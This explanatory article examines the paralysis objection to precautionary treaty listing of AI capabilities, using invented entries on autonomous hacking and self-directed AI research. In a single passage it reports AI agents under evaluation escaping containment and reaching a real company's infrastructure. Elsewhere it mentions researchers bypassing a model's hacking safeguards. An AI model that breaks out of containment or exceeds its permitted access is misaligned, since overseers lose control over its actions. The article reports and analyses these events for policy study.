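# The paralysis objection to listing AI capabilities in a treaty as a precaution

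## What does it mean to list an AI capability as a precaution?

The paralysis objection is a criticism of the precautionary principle, the family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before it is scientifically certain. According to the objection, best known from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, precaution applied consistently forbids every option, because both restricting something and doing nothing carry risks. The principle and the objection developed in environmental law, and both now apply to artificial intelligence. If a treaty body restricts an AI capability because it suspects the capability could lead to disaster, people who defend computer networks may lose a tool they need, development may move to countries outside the treaty, and benefits may come late or never. How much those drawbacks count against the restriction depends partly on what the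 body has decided and how much proof it required.

### How a schedule works

Many treaties keep the items they control in an annex, often called a schedule, which the parties can change without renegotiating the treaty. The main text sets out the duties, such as licensing exports or ending production, and the schedule names the items they apply to. Listing is the decision to add an item to the schedule. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of toxic chemicals and their precursors, and CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade, has three appendices of species. This arrangement suits a field that changes faster than treaties can be renegotiated. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of nuclear, chemical, biosecurity and export-control agreements, includes mechanisms for adapting to rapid technological change among its lessons for AI.

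The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which controls long-lived toxic chemicals, is a good model of listing on incomplete evidence. Any party may propose a chemical. A committee of government-nominated experts screens the proposal against fixed criteria, writes a risk profile, and examines possible controls along with their social and economic effects. The committee makes a recommendation, and the Conference of the Parties decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting. Under Article 8, a lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop a proposal from going forward, and the conference must decide "in a precautionary manner". Once a chemical is listed, parties must end or restrict its production and use, subject to any exemptions in the entry. A party that cannot accept the entry has a year to opt out.

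For AI, the most detailed text of this kind is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its writers say that they are not policymakers and offer the draft as an illustration. Under the draft, a technical secretariat would propose changes to definitions and safeguards. An Executive Council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would vote on those changes, and a conference of all parties would adopt and revise the annexes on the council's recommendation. The head of the secretariat could also change some limits immediately, including the boundaries of restricted research, "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

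The emergency power has no matching test for the risk of acting. Exemptions, such as those for medical technology, need a two-thirds vote of the council, while most of its other decisions need a simple majority. A critic of precaution would cite both provisions.

The same draft shows why capabilities are awkward to list. It caps the computation used to train an AI. According to the draft, limiting what the trained system can do would be better, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. Unlike a chemist, who knows which molecule the factory is about to make, an AI developer may find out only from tests on a finished model that it has a listed capability. So an entry for a capability needs a test, and a rule for what happens to a model that shows the capability when nobody intended it to.

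### The weak and the strong form

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration is the standard statement of the weak form of the precautionary principle. When the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. This removes one excuse for delay but does not oblige a government to take any particular measure. Strictly, a cost-effective measure is one that provides a given amount of protection at the lowest cost, a less demanding test than whether its benefits exceed its costs. A treaty body that followed the weak form could list an AI capability while scientists still disagreed about the danger, but it would have to ask whether a cheaper measure would protect people equally well.

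The strong form of precaution goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Article 11(b) of the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, covers activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature. It requires their proponents to show first that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". People can therefore weigh benefits against damage only once they understand the damage. Applied literally to AI, this rule would stop a great deal, since developers cannot fully explain the inner workings of their own models.

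Neither the Charter nor the Rio Declaration is a treaty. The superintelligence draft would be one, and it leans towards the strong form. If Anyone Builds It would have parties abstain from anything that materially advances towards superintelligence because of "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce" it. Development that breaks the draft's limits without authorisation would be presumed to aim at superintelligence.

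It is unsettled whether international law requires precaution outside environmental matters. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, ruling on hormone-treated beef, said the precautionary principle's status was still debated and declined to decide whether it had become customary law, which binds states through their general practice. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach may help to interpret a treaty but does not automatically reverse the burden of proof. A year later a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal, in an advisory opinion on deep-seabed mining, saw a trend towards customary status. Both the court and the chamber were dealing with environmental protection, where the principle is best established. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is already a general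 principle of international law and obliges states to act on AI's extinction risk, though they accept that its exact legal contours remain debated. A treaty body does not need to settle the question, because the parties can bind themselves by writing precaution into their treaty, as the parties to the Stockholm Convention did.

### Uncertainty, and the risks of acting

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" only for situations in which people can measure the probabilities. For example, a fire insurer cannot tell which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will. Under deep uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns deep uncertainty. Druzin and colleagues write that most of the experts who warn of catastrophe claim only that the risk is unclear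 and so nobody can discount it, not that catastrophe is likely.

Some made-up numbers show why this matters to a body that has to vote. Suppose listing a capability causes a certain loss of 1 unit to the world, and has probability *p* of preventing a loss of 1,000 units. Listing is worthwhile on average if 1,000 × *p* is greater than 1, so *p* must be above 0.1%. Suppose also that experts' estimates of *p* range from 0.01% to 10%. The average loss prevented then ranges from 0.1 units, well below the 1 unit lost by listing, to 100 units, far above it. A better estimate of the loss from listing would hardly help, because nearly all the disagreement is about *p*.

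Precautions often create risks of their own. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk", and any danger that the measure creates or increases a "countervailing risk". If a treaty bans AI that breaks into software, the target risk is a wave of automated break-ins. One countervailing risk is that software companies leave open security holes that the banned systems would have found. That risk may be just as hard to quantify, so the effects of a ban can be uncertain too. A treaty body can make a mistaken listing, by restricting a capability it should have left free, or a missed listing, by leaving free one it should have restricted.

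### What exists in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no treaty lists an AI capability in a schedule. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in 2024, as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles general, and it asks each party to assess for itself whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list chemicals. In March 2026 the organisation that runs that convention published a report on how AI tools affect it. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the organisation has no power to make a private company hand over its model evaluations for outside review.

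The closest negotiation to a listing concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states add a protocol for each class of weapon. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the protocol banning blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. The record on autonomous weapons is poor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

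Much of the explanation is procedural. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. In October the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to five for negotiations, with the United States and Russia among the five, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A majority of that size would have easily carried the proposal under a three-quarters rule like the Stockholm Convention's. But the proposal still would not have bound a state that opted out, and some of the states that voted no are developing the weapons.

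For the most advanced general-purpose models, the official proposals are looser. In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A threshold that triggers a meeting would be a step towards a schedule, but the states that meet would not have to restrict anything. The call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, and neither the United States nor China was among the signatories at its launch.

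Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister went further and proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, a broad treaty of principles and institutions. States could attach annexes later. But he also told the General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt, citing superpower rivalry and the money at stake (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

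More statements followed in November, but no restrictions. On the 9th, governments and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a shared framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*), which he wants within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a global dialogue in May 2027 (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

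The campaigner Andrea Miotti, who heads the non-profit ControlAI, argued in Persuasion for an international ban on developing superintelligence, which he describes as AI that is fully autonomous and vastly more capable than humans. He thinks states could police the ban because one Taiwanese firm makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch firm builds the machines that make them, and the data centres are large enough to show up in satellite images. Under his proposal, participating countries would respond to violations elsewhere with export controls or sanctions. He repeated the demand in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

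The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, asks for something closer to a capability listing. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), its president calls on every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. The demand is for immediate action by national governments, and it includes no procedure for deciding which capability to halt next.

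Superintelligence would also make a poor schedule entry. *If Anyone Builds It* defines it as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so a working schedule would need narrower items.

### Two invented entries

The two entries below are invented test cases for the paralysis objection. Neither comes from a treaty or a government's proposal.

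> **Entry A (invented).** AI systems that find and exploit software flaws without human help.
>
> **Entry B (invented).** AI systems that carry out AI research without human direction.

Listing has the same legal effect for both. Each party must forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to develop, operate or transfer a listed system. Transfer includes publishing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Developers must test new models for the capability and may not deploy any model that shows it.

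Entry A covers a system that does everything between the choice of a target and a working break-in, even if a person chooses the target. Listing would forbid a company to build or sell such a system, or to run it even against the company's own software. This plain version has no exemption for defenders. A scanner that reports suspected flaws without exploiting them would stay legal, as would an assistant that a human tester directs at each step. The treaty body would have some evidence of the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. A few incidents in testing provide far less data than insurers have on fires, but they are a start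 on measuring the risk.

Entry B covers a system that picks its own research questions, runs the experiments and uses the results to make AI more capable, with nobody setting its direction. Listing it would forbid companies to build or run such a system. People could still do AI research with AI tools that they direct, and the entry would not cover AI that does research in biology or mathematics. The superintelligence draft is far wider because it would restrict any research, by humans or machines, that improves the methods for making frontier models. Entry B targets the risk that AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them. There is no count of past cases from which to estimate this risk, so a body voting on Entry B would face much more uncertainty than one voting on Entry A. It would also have to define "direction". If a signature is enough, a company could stay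 outside the entry by having an employee approve every plan the system produced without reading any.

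## Why is precaution said to forbid every option?

Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle gives no direction, because it forbids restriction, inaction and everything in between. This differs from the most common complaint about precaution, which is that it costs too much because no country can afford to guard against every remote danger. Sunstein thinks that complaint is partly right but incomplete. Financial ruin is itself a danger, so a precautionary rule should also forbid precautions that would cause it.

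### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein attacks a demanding version of the strong form. Under it, a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The risk has to be scientifically plausible, so one crank's warning would not be enough, but the bar is very low. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

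1. The strong form forbids any option that carries a plausible risk of serious harm, until somebody shows that the option is safe.
2. Leaving an activity unrestricted carries such a risk.
3. Restricting the activity also carries such a risk, because a restriction can take away benefits, push people towards dangerous substitutes or make them poorer.
4. Partial restrictions carry some of each risk.
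5. Nobody can show that any of these options is safe.
6. The strong form therefore forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

Most of Sunstein's examples support step 3. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps good drugs from them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in drinking water. In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Sunstein points out that the stricter limit might cause deaths too. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug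 wells with even worse water.

The expense might also do harm, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. In a shorter article, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs. On those figures, spending $200 million a year would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. The stricter limit could therefore prevent many deaths on balance, or cause some.

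Sunstein does not vouch for any of these estimates, and researchers dispute whether the effect exists. But his argument does not depend on the estimates being right, because the strong form requires only a plausible risk, and reasonable people believe in this one. This low standard of evidence makes the strong form as easy to invoke against a restriction as against the activity being restricted. Ground-level ozone, for example, damages people's health, but there is some evidence that it also protects them from skin cancer and cataracts. The strong form would therefore demand both strict limits on ozone and no limits.

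In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein describes his claim as conceptual and calls the strongest forms of the principle incoherent. That is slightly too strong, because steps 2 to 5 are claims about facts. If a restriction had no plausible way of causing serious harm, the strong form could recommend it without conflict. Sunstein thinks such restrictions are the exception, and he is probably right when the standard of evidence is this low, but a critic still has to name the risk that each restriction would create.

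### The argument applied to Entry A

Entry A would ban AI systems that find and exploit software flaws without human help. Suppose the treaty contains the strong form, and that this form applies to everything the treaty body might do, including doing nothing.

If the body leaves the capability unlisted, criminals might use such systems to break into thousands of hospitals or power companies at once. That is plausible, especially after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Nobody can rule it out, so the strong form forbids leaving the capability unlisted.

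If the body lists the capability, a hospital's security team can no longer run a system with that capability on the hospital's own software. A flaw that the system would have found might go unfixed until an attacker finds it, and patients might die. Nobody can rule this out either, so the strong form also forbids listing.

A compromise does not help. The body could let licensed security companies use the systems, but a licensed company might lose control of a system, and hospitals that could not afford a licensed company would remain exposed. The body could postpone the vote for a year to gather evidence, but the capability would stay unlisted in the meantime, which the strong form already rules out.

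The strong form, as Sunstein defines it, applies to any option that carries a plausible risk of serious harm, and all of these do. One of these dangers may be much bigger than the other, but the definition does not take that into account.

Entry B, on AI that carries out AI research without human direction, has the same problem. AI systems might improve their successors faster than people can check them if this capability is not listed, but listing it might mean that the world loses automated research into making AI safer. There is less evidence for either danger than for those in Entry A, but that doesn't matter under a rule that accepts speculation.

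### Why people miss the conflict

Many people find the strong form useful even though, on this objection, it forbids every option. Sunstein argues that they notice only some of the risks, so the strong form seems to forbid only some of the options. He attributes this selective attention to five habits of mind.

One is loss aversion, which means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. In experiments, people who owned a coffee mug valued it much more than people who did not. The harm from a new technology is a loss compared with how things are now, while the benefits that a ban prevents are missed gains. People therefore feel the harm more strongly than the missed benefits, even if the two are the same size.

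People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Demand for earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then falls steadily as the memory fades. The danger of a new technology is often easy to picture, while the danger of restricting it takes several steps of reasoning to see.

When an outcome is frightening enough, people may hardly consider its probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. For a $20 penalty instead of a shock, the median answers were $1 and $18.

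Trust in nature is another of the five. Many people assume that what is natural is safe and that danger comes from human meddling, but Sunstein cites figures for England in which man-made sources caused only 25 of the 1,265 yearly cancer deaths from ionising radiation.

Finally, people overlook side effects. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region. Many caused disasters by fixing one problem at a time, for example by adding cattle until the animals overgrazed the land. Similarly, parents in New York City demanded in 1993 that schools remove asbestos, even though experts thought the risk was tiny. Many changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks.

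A treaty body voting on Entry A could easily make some of these mistakes. News outlets report a break-in by an AI agent, but not a flaw that stays open because the treaty banned the system that would have found it. If a criminal later uses the flaw, few people will think to blame the treaty. Trust in nature matters less here, because software has no natural state. Loss aversion could work against the listing once banks and hospitals rely on these systems, because a ban would then take away something they have. The same entry might therefore look cautious in one year and reckless a few years later.

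None of this psychology shows that a particular restriction is a mistake. Sunstein himself thought the facts justified aggressive controls on greenhouse gases. He also accepts that people are biased in the other direction, since officials neglect distant risks and most people are too optimistic. A precautionary rule might be a crude but useful correction. He replies that there are often neglected interests on both sides. For instance, a rule that makes officials pay more attention to the environment does not settle whether to build a nuclear plant or a coal plant.

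### Peterson's formal version

The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove that precaution fails even as a way of ranking options. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he proposes requirements that any reasonable decision rule ought to meet, then proves two impossibility theorems showing that no version of the precautionary principle can meet them. He concludes that nobody can reasonably apply the principle to decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes.

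The argument below is much simpler than Peterson's theorems, but it shows how a conflict of this kind arises. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that option *x* leads to a catastrophe, and assume that the catastrophe is equally bad whichever option leads to it. Write *x* ≻ *y* for "*x* is better than *y*". Here are three conditions that might each seem reasonable:

- **Precaution:** an option that is less likely to lead to the catastrophe is better. If *p*(*x*) < *p*(*y*), then *x* ≻ *y*.
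- **Trade-off:** a large enough benefit can justify some small increase in the probability of catastrophe. There is at least one pair of options *a* and *b* such that *p*(*a*) < *p*(*b*) and yet *b* ≻ *a*.
- **Asymmetry:** two options cannot each be better than the other. If *x* ≻ *y*, then it is false that *y* ≻ *x*.

The conflict takes three steps:

1. Take the pair of options that Trade-off describes. We have *p*(*a*) < *p*(*b*) and *b* ≻ *a*.
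2. Since *p*(*a*) < *p*(*b*), Precaution gives *a* ≻ *b*.
3. So *a* and *b* are each better than the other, which Asymmetry rules out.

At least one condition must be dropped, and a numerical example may help identify which. Suppose that option *a* has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. Option *b* has a 1.01 in 1,000,000 chance, but it also prevents a million deaths from disease. The extra risk from *b* amounts to 80 deaths on average, so most people would choose *b*. Precaution requires choosing *a*, and would still require it if *b* saved a billion people.

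This failure differs from the one Sunstein describes. When someone can put a probability of catastrophe on each option, at least one option always has the lowest, so Precaution never forbids them all. Its flaw is that it ignores everything except the catastrophe. A treaty drafter could escape Sunstein's objection by replacing "avoid any option that might cause serious harm" with "choose the option least likely to cause a catastrophe", but the new rule would have this flaw.

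Boyer-Kassem rejected Peterson's conclusion in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that Boyer-Kassem did not question the logical validity of the theorem. But a valid proof establishes its conclusion only if its assumptions are true. In his rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem defended his objections and maintained that Peterson had not proved his case.

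The simplified argument can be challenged in the same way, by rejecting Trade-off on the grounds that no benefit can compensate for human extinction. That view is consistent, but it means that no benefit could justify even a one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance of extinction, and almost any big decision might change the chance by that much.

A better reply is that Precaution misstates the precautionary principle. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, for example, only removes an excuse for delay and does not rank options by their probability of catastrophe. One could also reply that Precaution applies only when we know which option is more likely to end in catastrophe. Experts might disagree even about that for Entry B, and then Precaution gives no answer. This avoids the contradiction but does not much help a body that has to vote.

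Peterson also says his theorems do not make the precautionary principle irrelevant. They count against using it as a rule for choosing between options, but not against other uses, such as deciding who has to supply the evidence.

### Can the burden of proof rescue the strong form?

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the American law professor Noah Sachs argues that Sunstein has attacked a caricature. Sachs defines the strong form in two parts: serious threats call for regulation by default, even when the science is uncertain, and anyone who wants to go ahead has to overcome that default. The legislature decides how they can do so. It might require them to meet a safety standard or show that the benefits exceed the harms, but they never have to prove that there is no risk. Sachs also quotes Sunstein's concession in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which makes the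 same case at greater length, that the strongest version may be "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold".

Sachs points to laws that already work this way. Every American state forbids people to practise medicine until they prove that they are qualified. This creates a countervailing risk by limiting the number of doctors, and about 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health professionals when Sachs was writing. That risk did not paralyse legislators, who decided that unqualified doctors were the worse problem.

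His example of DDT is even closer to an AI treaty, because it comes from the Stockholm Convention. Critics of precaution often mention this insecticide, which harms the environment but kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The convention's negotiators banned it worldwide but let countries register to keep using it against mosquitoes. The DDT entry therefore addresses both the target risk of environmental harm and the countervailing risk of malaria.

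Sachs rejects step 1 of the numbered argument. His rule applies to whoever carries out the risky activity and not to the government that restricts it, so nobody has to prove that the restriction is safe. This removes the contradiction, but he then has to explain why the two sides should be treated differently. He does so partly on the moral ground that people who create a risk should have to investigate it and justify it to everyone else. That is a good reason to make AI companies pay for tests, but a much weaker reason to overlook the hospital whose software stays vulnerable, since the hospital did not create the risk.

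Sachs's version also leaves the hardest choices to the legislature. Sunstein had already written that people can amend the principle to avoid paralysis, but that it then looks more and more like an ordinary weighing of benefits against costs. I think he is right about the standard of proof, but the burden of proof still matters because when evidence is scarce, whoever has to supply it tends to lose. According to Sachs, the EPA could not even take asbestos off the market, because the chemicals law of 1976 required it to justify restrictions through extensive cost-benefit analysis.

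Sachs's defence does not cover Entry A as drafted, because the entry gives developers no way to overcome the ban. A version consistent with his defence would ban the systems unless a developer showed, for example, that its system attacks only software whose owner has agreed to the attack. For Entry B, the developer might have to show that people can still check each new system before it builds the next. There is no agreed test for that, so the burden of proof could amount to a ban.

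Shifting the burden of proof also requires someone to bear it. Sachs admits that this does not work for natural disasters or contagious diseases, which have no proponent. A similar problem would arise if a developer published a model's weights and thousands of strangers downloaded them. The treaty body could make the developer prove its case before publication, but afterwards it would be unclear who should bear the burden.

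### Steel's consistency requirement

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), replies with a consistency requirement, under which the standard that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. Restrictions are still subject to scrutiny under this requirement.

To apply this to a listing, the treaty body first has to set a minimum severity of harm and a minimum strength of evidence. It may consider listing a capability if strong enough evidence points to a severe enough harm. It then applies the same two minimums to the listing. If strong enough evidence suggests that the listing would itself cause a severe enough harm, the listing fails, and the body has to look for a different measure.

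If *e* is "a plausible story" and *h* is "some deaths", then Entry A fails, because there is a plausible story in which the ban leads to deaths in a hospital, which is Sunstein's result again. If the body raises *e* and asks for documented incidents or tests that others can repeat, the July 2026 incident would be part of the case for listing. Opponents might have equally good evidence that security teams depend on these systems and that people would die without them, but they would have to produce it to defeat the listing.

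The body could instead leave *e* low and raise *h* to, say, 100,000 deaths. Attacks on many hospitals and power stations at once might conceivably kill that many people. A few unrepaired flaws would not, but a ban that left the whole internet easier to attack might.

So consistency does not always lead to paralysis, but the result depends heavily on where the body sets the levels. Governments that already want a listing could pick levels that produce one. The treaty could make this harder by fixing the levels before anyone proposes a capability. Even then, a consistent listing can be a bad one. If *h* is 100,000 deaths, a ban certain to cause 90,000 deaths would pass the test. Consistency can rule out precautions that defeat themselves, but the body would need another reason to choose among the rest.

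### The weak form

The paralysis objection does not apply to the weak form of the precautionary principle, and Sunstein never claimed that it did. Under the weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against AI break-ins or measures to protect the hospitals that a ban would expose. These two applications do not contradict each other, because neither forbids anything.

Critics complain that the weak form is empty. Sunstein calls it a truism, though a useful one, since companies often demand proof of harm before they will accept regulation. Defenders reply that it was never meant as a complete decision rule. Sachs cites the legal scholar John Applegate, who argues that the principle is mainly about procedure and evidence. It removes one bad argument for doing nothing, but people still have to decide what to do.

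Sunstein suggests making the weak form more useful by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence controls. A treaty body could start by funding research on the danger in Entry B and requiring companies to report what their systems can do, and postpone a ban until it knew more. But evidence about AI that improves itself might arrive too late to be useful.

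### Which listing rules survive?

The objection affects different wordings of a listing rule very differently. The rules below are invented.

| Rule | What the objection does to it |
|---|---|
| "No party or treaty body may choose any course that may cause serious harm, unless someone shows that it is safe." | Defeats it. The rule forbids listing, not listing and every compromise. |
| "The body shall list any capability that may cause serious harm, unless someone shows that it is safe." | Defeats the reasoning behind it whenever listing may also cause serious harm. The rule gives an answer only because it ignores that harm. |
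| "The body shall choose whichever option is least likely to cause a catastrophe." | Leaves it standing, but the rule lets no benefit outweigh even a tiny increase in risk. |
| "The body may list a capability that poses a serious threat. Developers who meet a stated safety standard may still use it." | Leaves it standing. The body needs other grounds for choosing the standard. |
| "The body shall list a capability if the evidence of serious harm reaches a fixed level, unless the evidence that listing would cause serious harm reaches the same level." | Leaves it standing. If both reach the level, the body has to find another measure. |
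| "Lack of scientific certainty is no reason to refuse a listing." | Leaves it standing, but the rule never requires a listing. |

The second rule is the one to watch for in practice because it looks workable. The emergency power in the draft superintelligence treaty comes close to this rule, since its use depends only on the risk of inaction. This does not make the power incoherent, and there may be good reasons for it in an emergency, but precaution alone does not justify it.

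Ahteensuu (2007) distinguishes the claim that the precautionary principle is flawed in itself from the claim that it is the wrong basis for a particular decision. If a rule requires a fixed level of evidence or includes a route for safe developers, opponents of a listing can no longer rely on the first claim. They have to show that the particular listing would do serious harm, which for Entry A means showing how much defenders would lose.

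## Would listing take AI away from defenders?

Entry A would take a tool away from defenders, because it has no exemption for them. People who favour the listing can accept this and still argue that attackers would lose more. Both sides can cite events from 2026. In June the US government forced two of the most capable models offline for 18 days, and in July AI agents taking a security test broke into a real company.

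### Why attack and defence need the same skill

Suppose a hospital's booking program sets aside memory for a name of up to 100 characters but never checks the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory and may change what the program does. Whoever discovers this flaw knows where it is and what triggers it. A defender can then add a length check and send out an update, while an attacker can try to work out a name that makes the hospital's computer run the attacker's instructions.

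Attackers and defenders often do the same work even after finding a flaw. Defenders write a "proof of concept", a short piece of code that triggers the flaw, to convince the software's maintainers that the problem is real and to let them check the repair. An attacker may be able to build on the same code. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the complaint that led to the US government's action in June centred on proofs of concept.

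Entry A's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Hendrix that a model cannot write secure code unless it can find the flaws in its own work (*Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, 2026). A company that sells a good programming assistant is therefore also selling a tool that finds flaws. The company can train the model to refuse to write attacks, but the model may still be able to write them, and people keep finding ways around refusals.

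Defenders would mostly lose scale. A human tester could still direct an AI assistant at each step, but only for as many hours as the tester works. Stamos said that there are very few top human bug finders and that they take weeks or months to find a single flaw, while a company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. This can be expensive. He mentioned that the security company Palo Alto Networks had reported spending about a million dollars running one model over its own code.

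### What decides who gains more

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. A made-up example shows how much this delay matters. Suppose AI would find a certain flaw on day 1 for a defender or day 10 for an attacker, while without AI, defenders would find it on day 200 and attackers on day 300. Suppose also that a repair normally takes 60 days to reach users.

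| Who has the AI system | Defender finds the flaw | Attacker finds the flaw | Users have the repair | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only defenders | Day 1 | Day 300 | Day 61 | 0 |
| Both | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 61 | 51 |
| Both, with repair in 5 days | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 6 | 0 |
| Only attackers | Day 200 | Day 10 | Day 260 | 250 |
| Nobody | Day 200 | Day 300 | Day 260 | 0 |

A ban that everyone obeyed would cut exposure from 51 days to zero. If only defenders obeyed it, exposure would rise to 250 days, or somewhat less if the attacks revealed the flaw. This could happen if attackers used models from outside the treaty. If repair were fast, there would be no exposure to remove, and a ban could only make things worse. The zero in the last row also depends on human defenders finding the flaw before attackers do, which they often fail to do.

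Repair is currently slow, at least for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found and its staff have reported. On 22 May, Openwall (2026) recorded that count as 1,596 flaws and 97 repairs, or about 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%. The proportion with a known repair doubled, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458 because Anthropic reported so many new flaws.

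These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models and may not hear of every repair. The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs strange and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. If the figures are roughly right, they weaken a common argument against listing. The number of flaws AI finds is a poor measure of what defenders would lose, because reporting a flaw makes software no safer if nobody repairs it. Reporting may even make the software less safe, since Anthropic publishes details of a flaw once its disclosure window has closed, when some maintainers may still be working on the repair.

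Companies with paid security staff do better. In a progress report, Anthropic described a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, and said Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A ban would mean fewer repairs at firms like these.

### The export-control case of June 2026

The most direct evidence on taking such a model away from defenders comes from an order the US government issued on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations it had vetted for defensive security work. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including separate AI systems, called classifiers, that blocked requests resembling hacking.

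Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this on 11 June. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

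The order arrived the next afternoon. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said customers could still use its other models.

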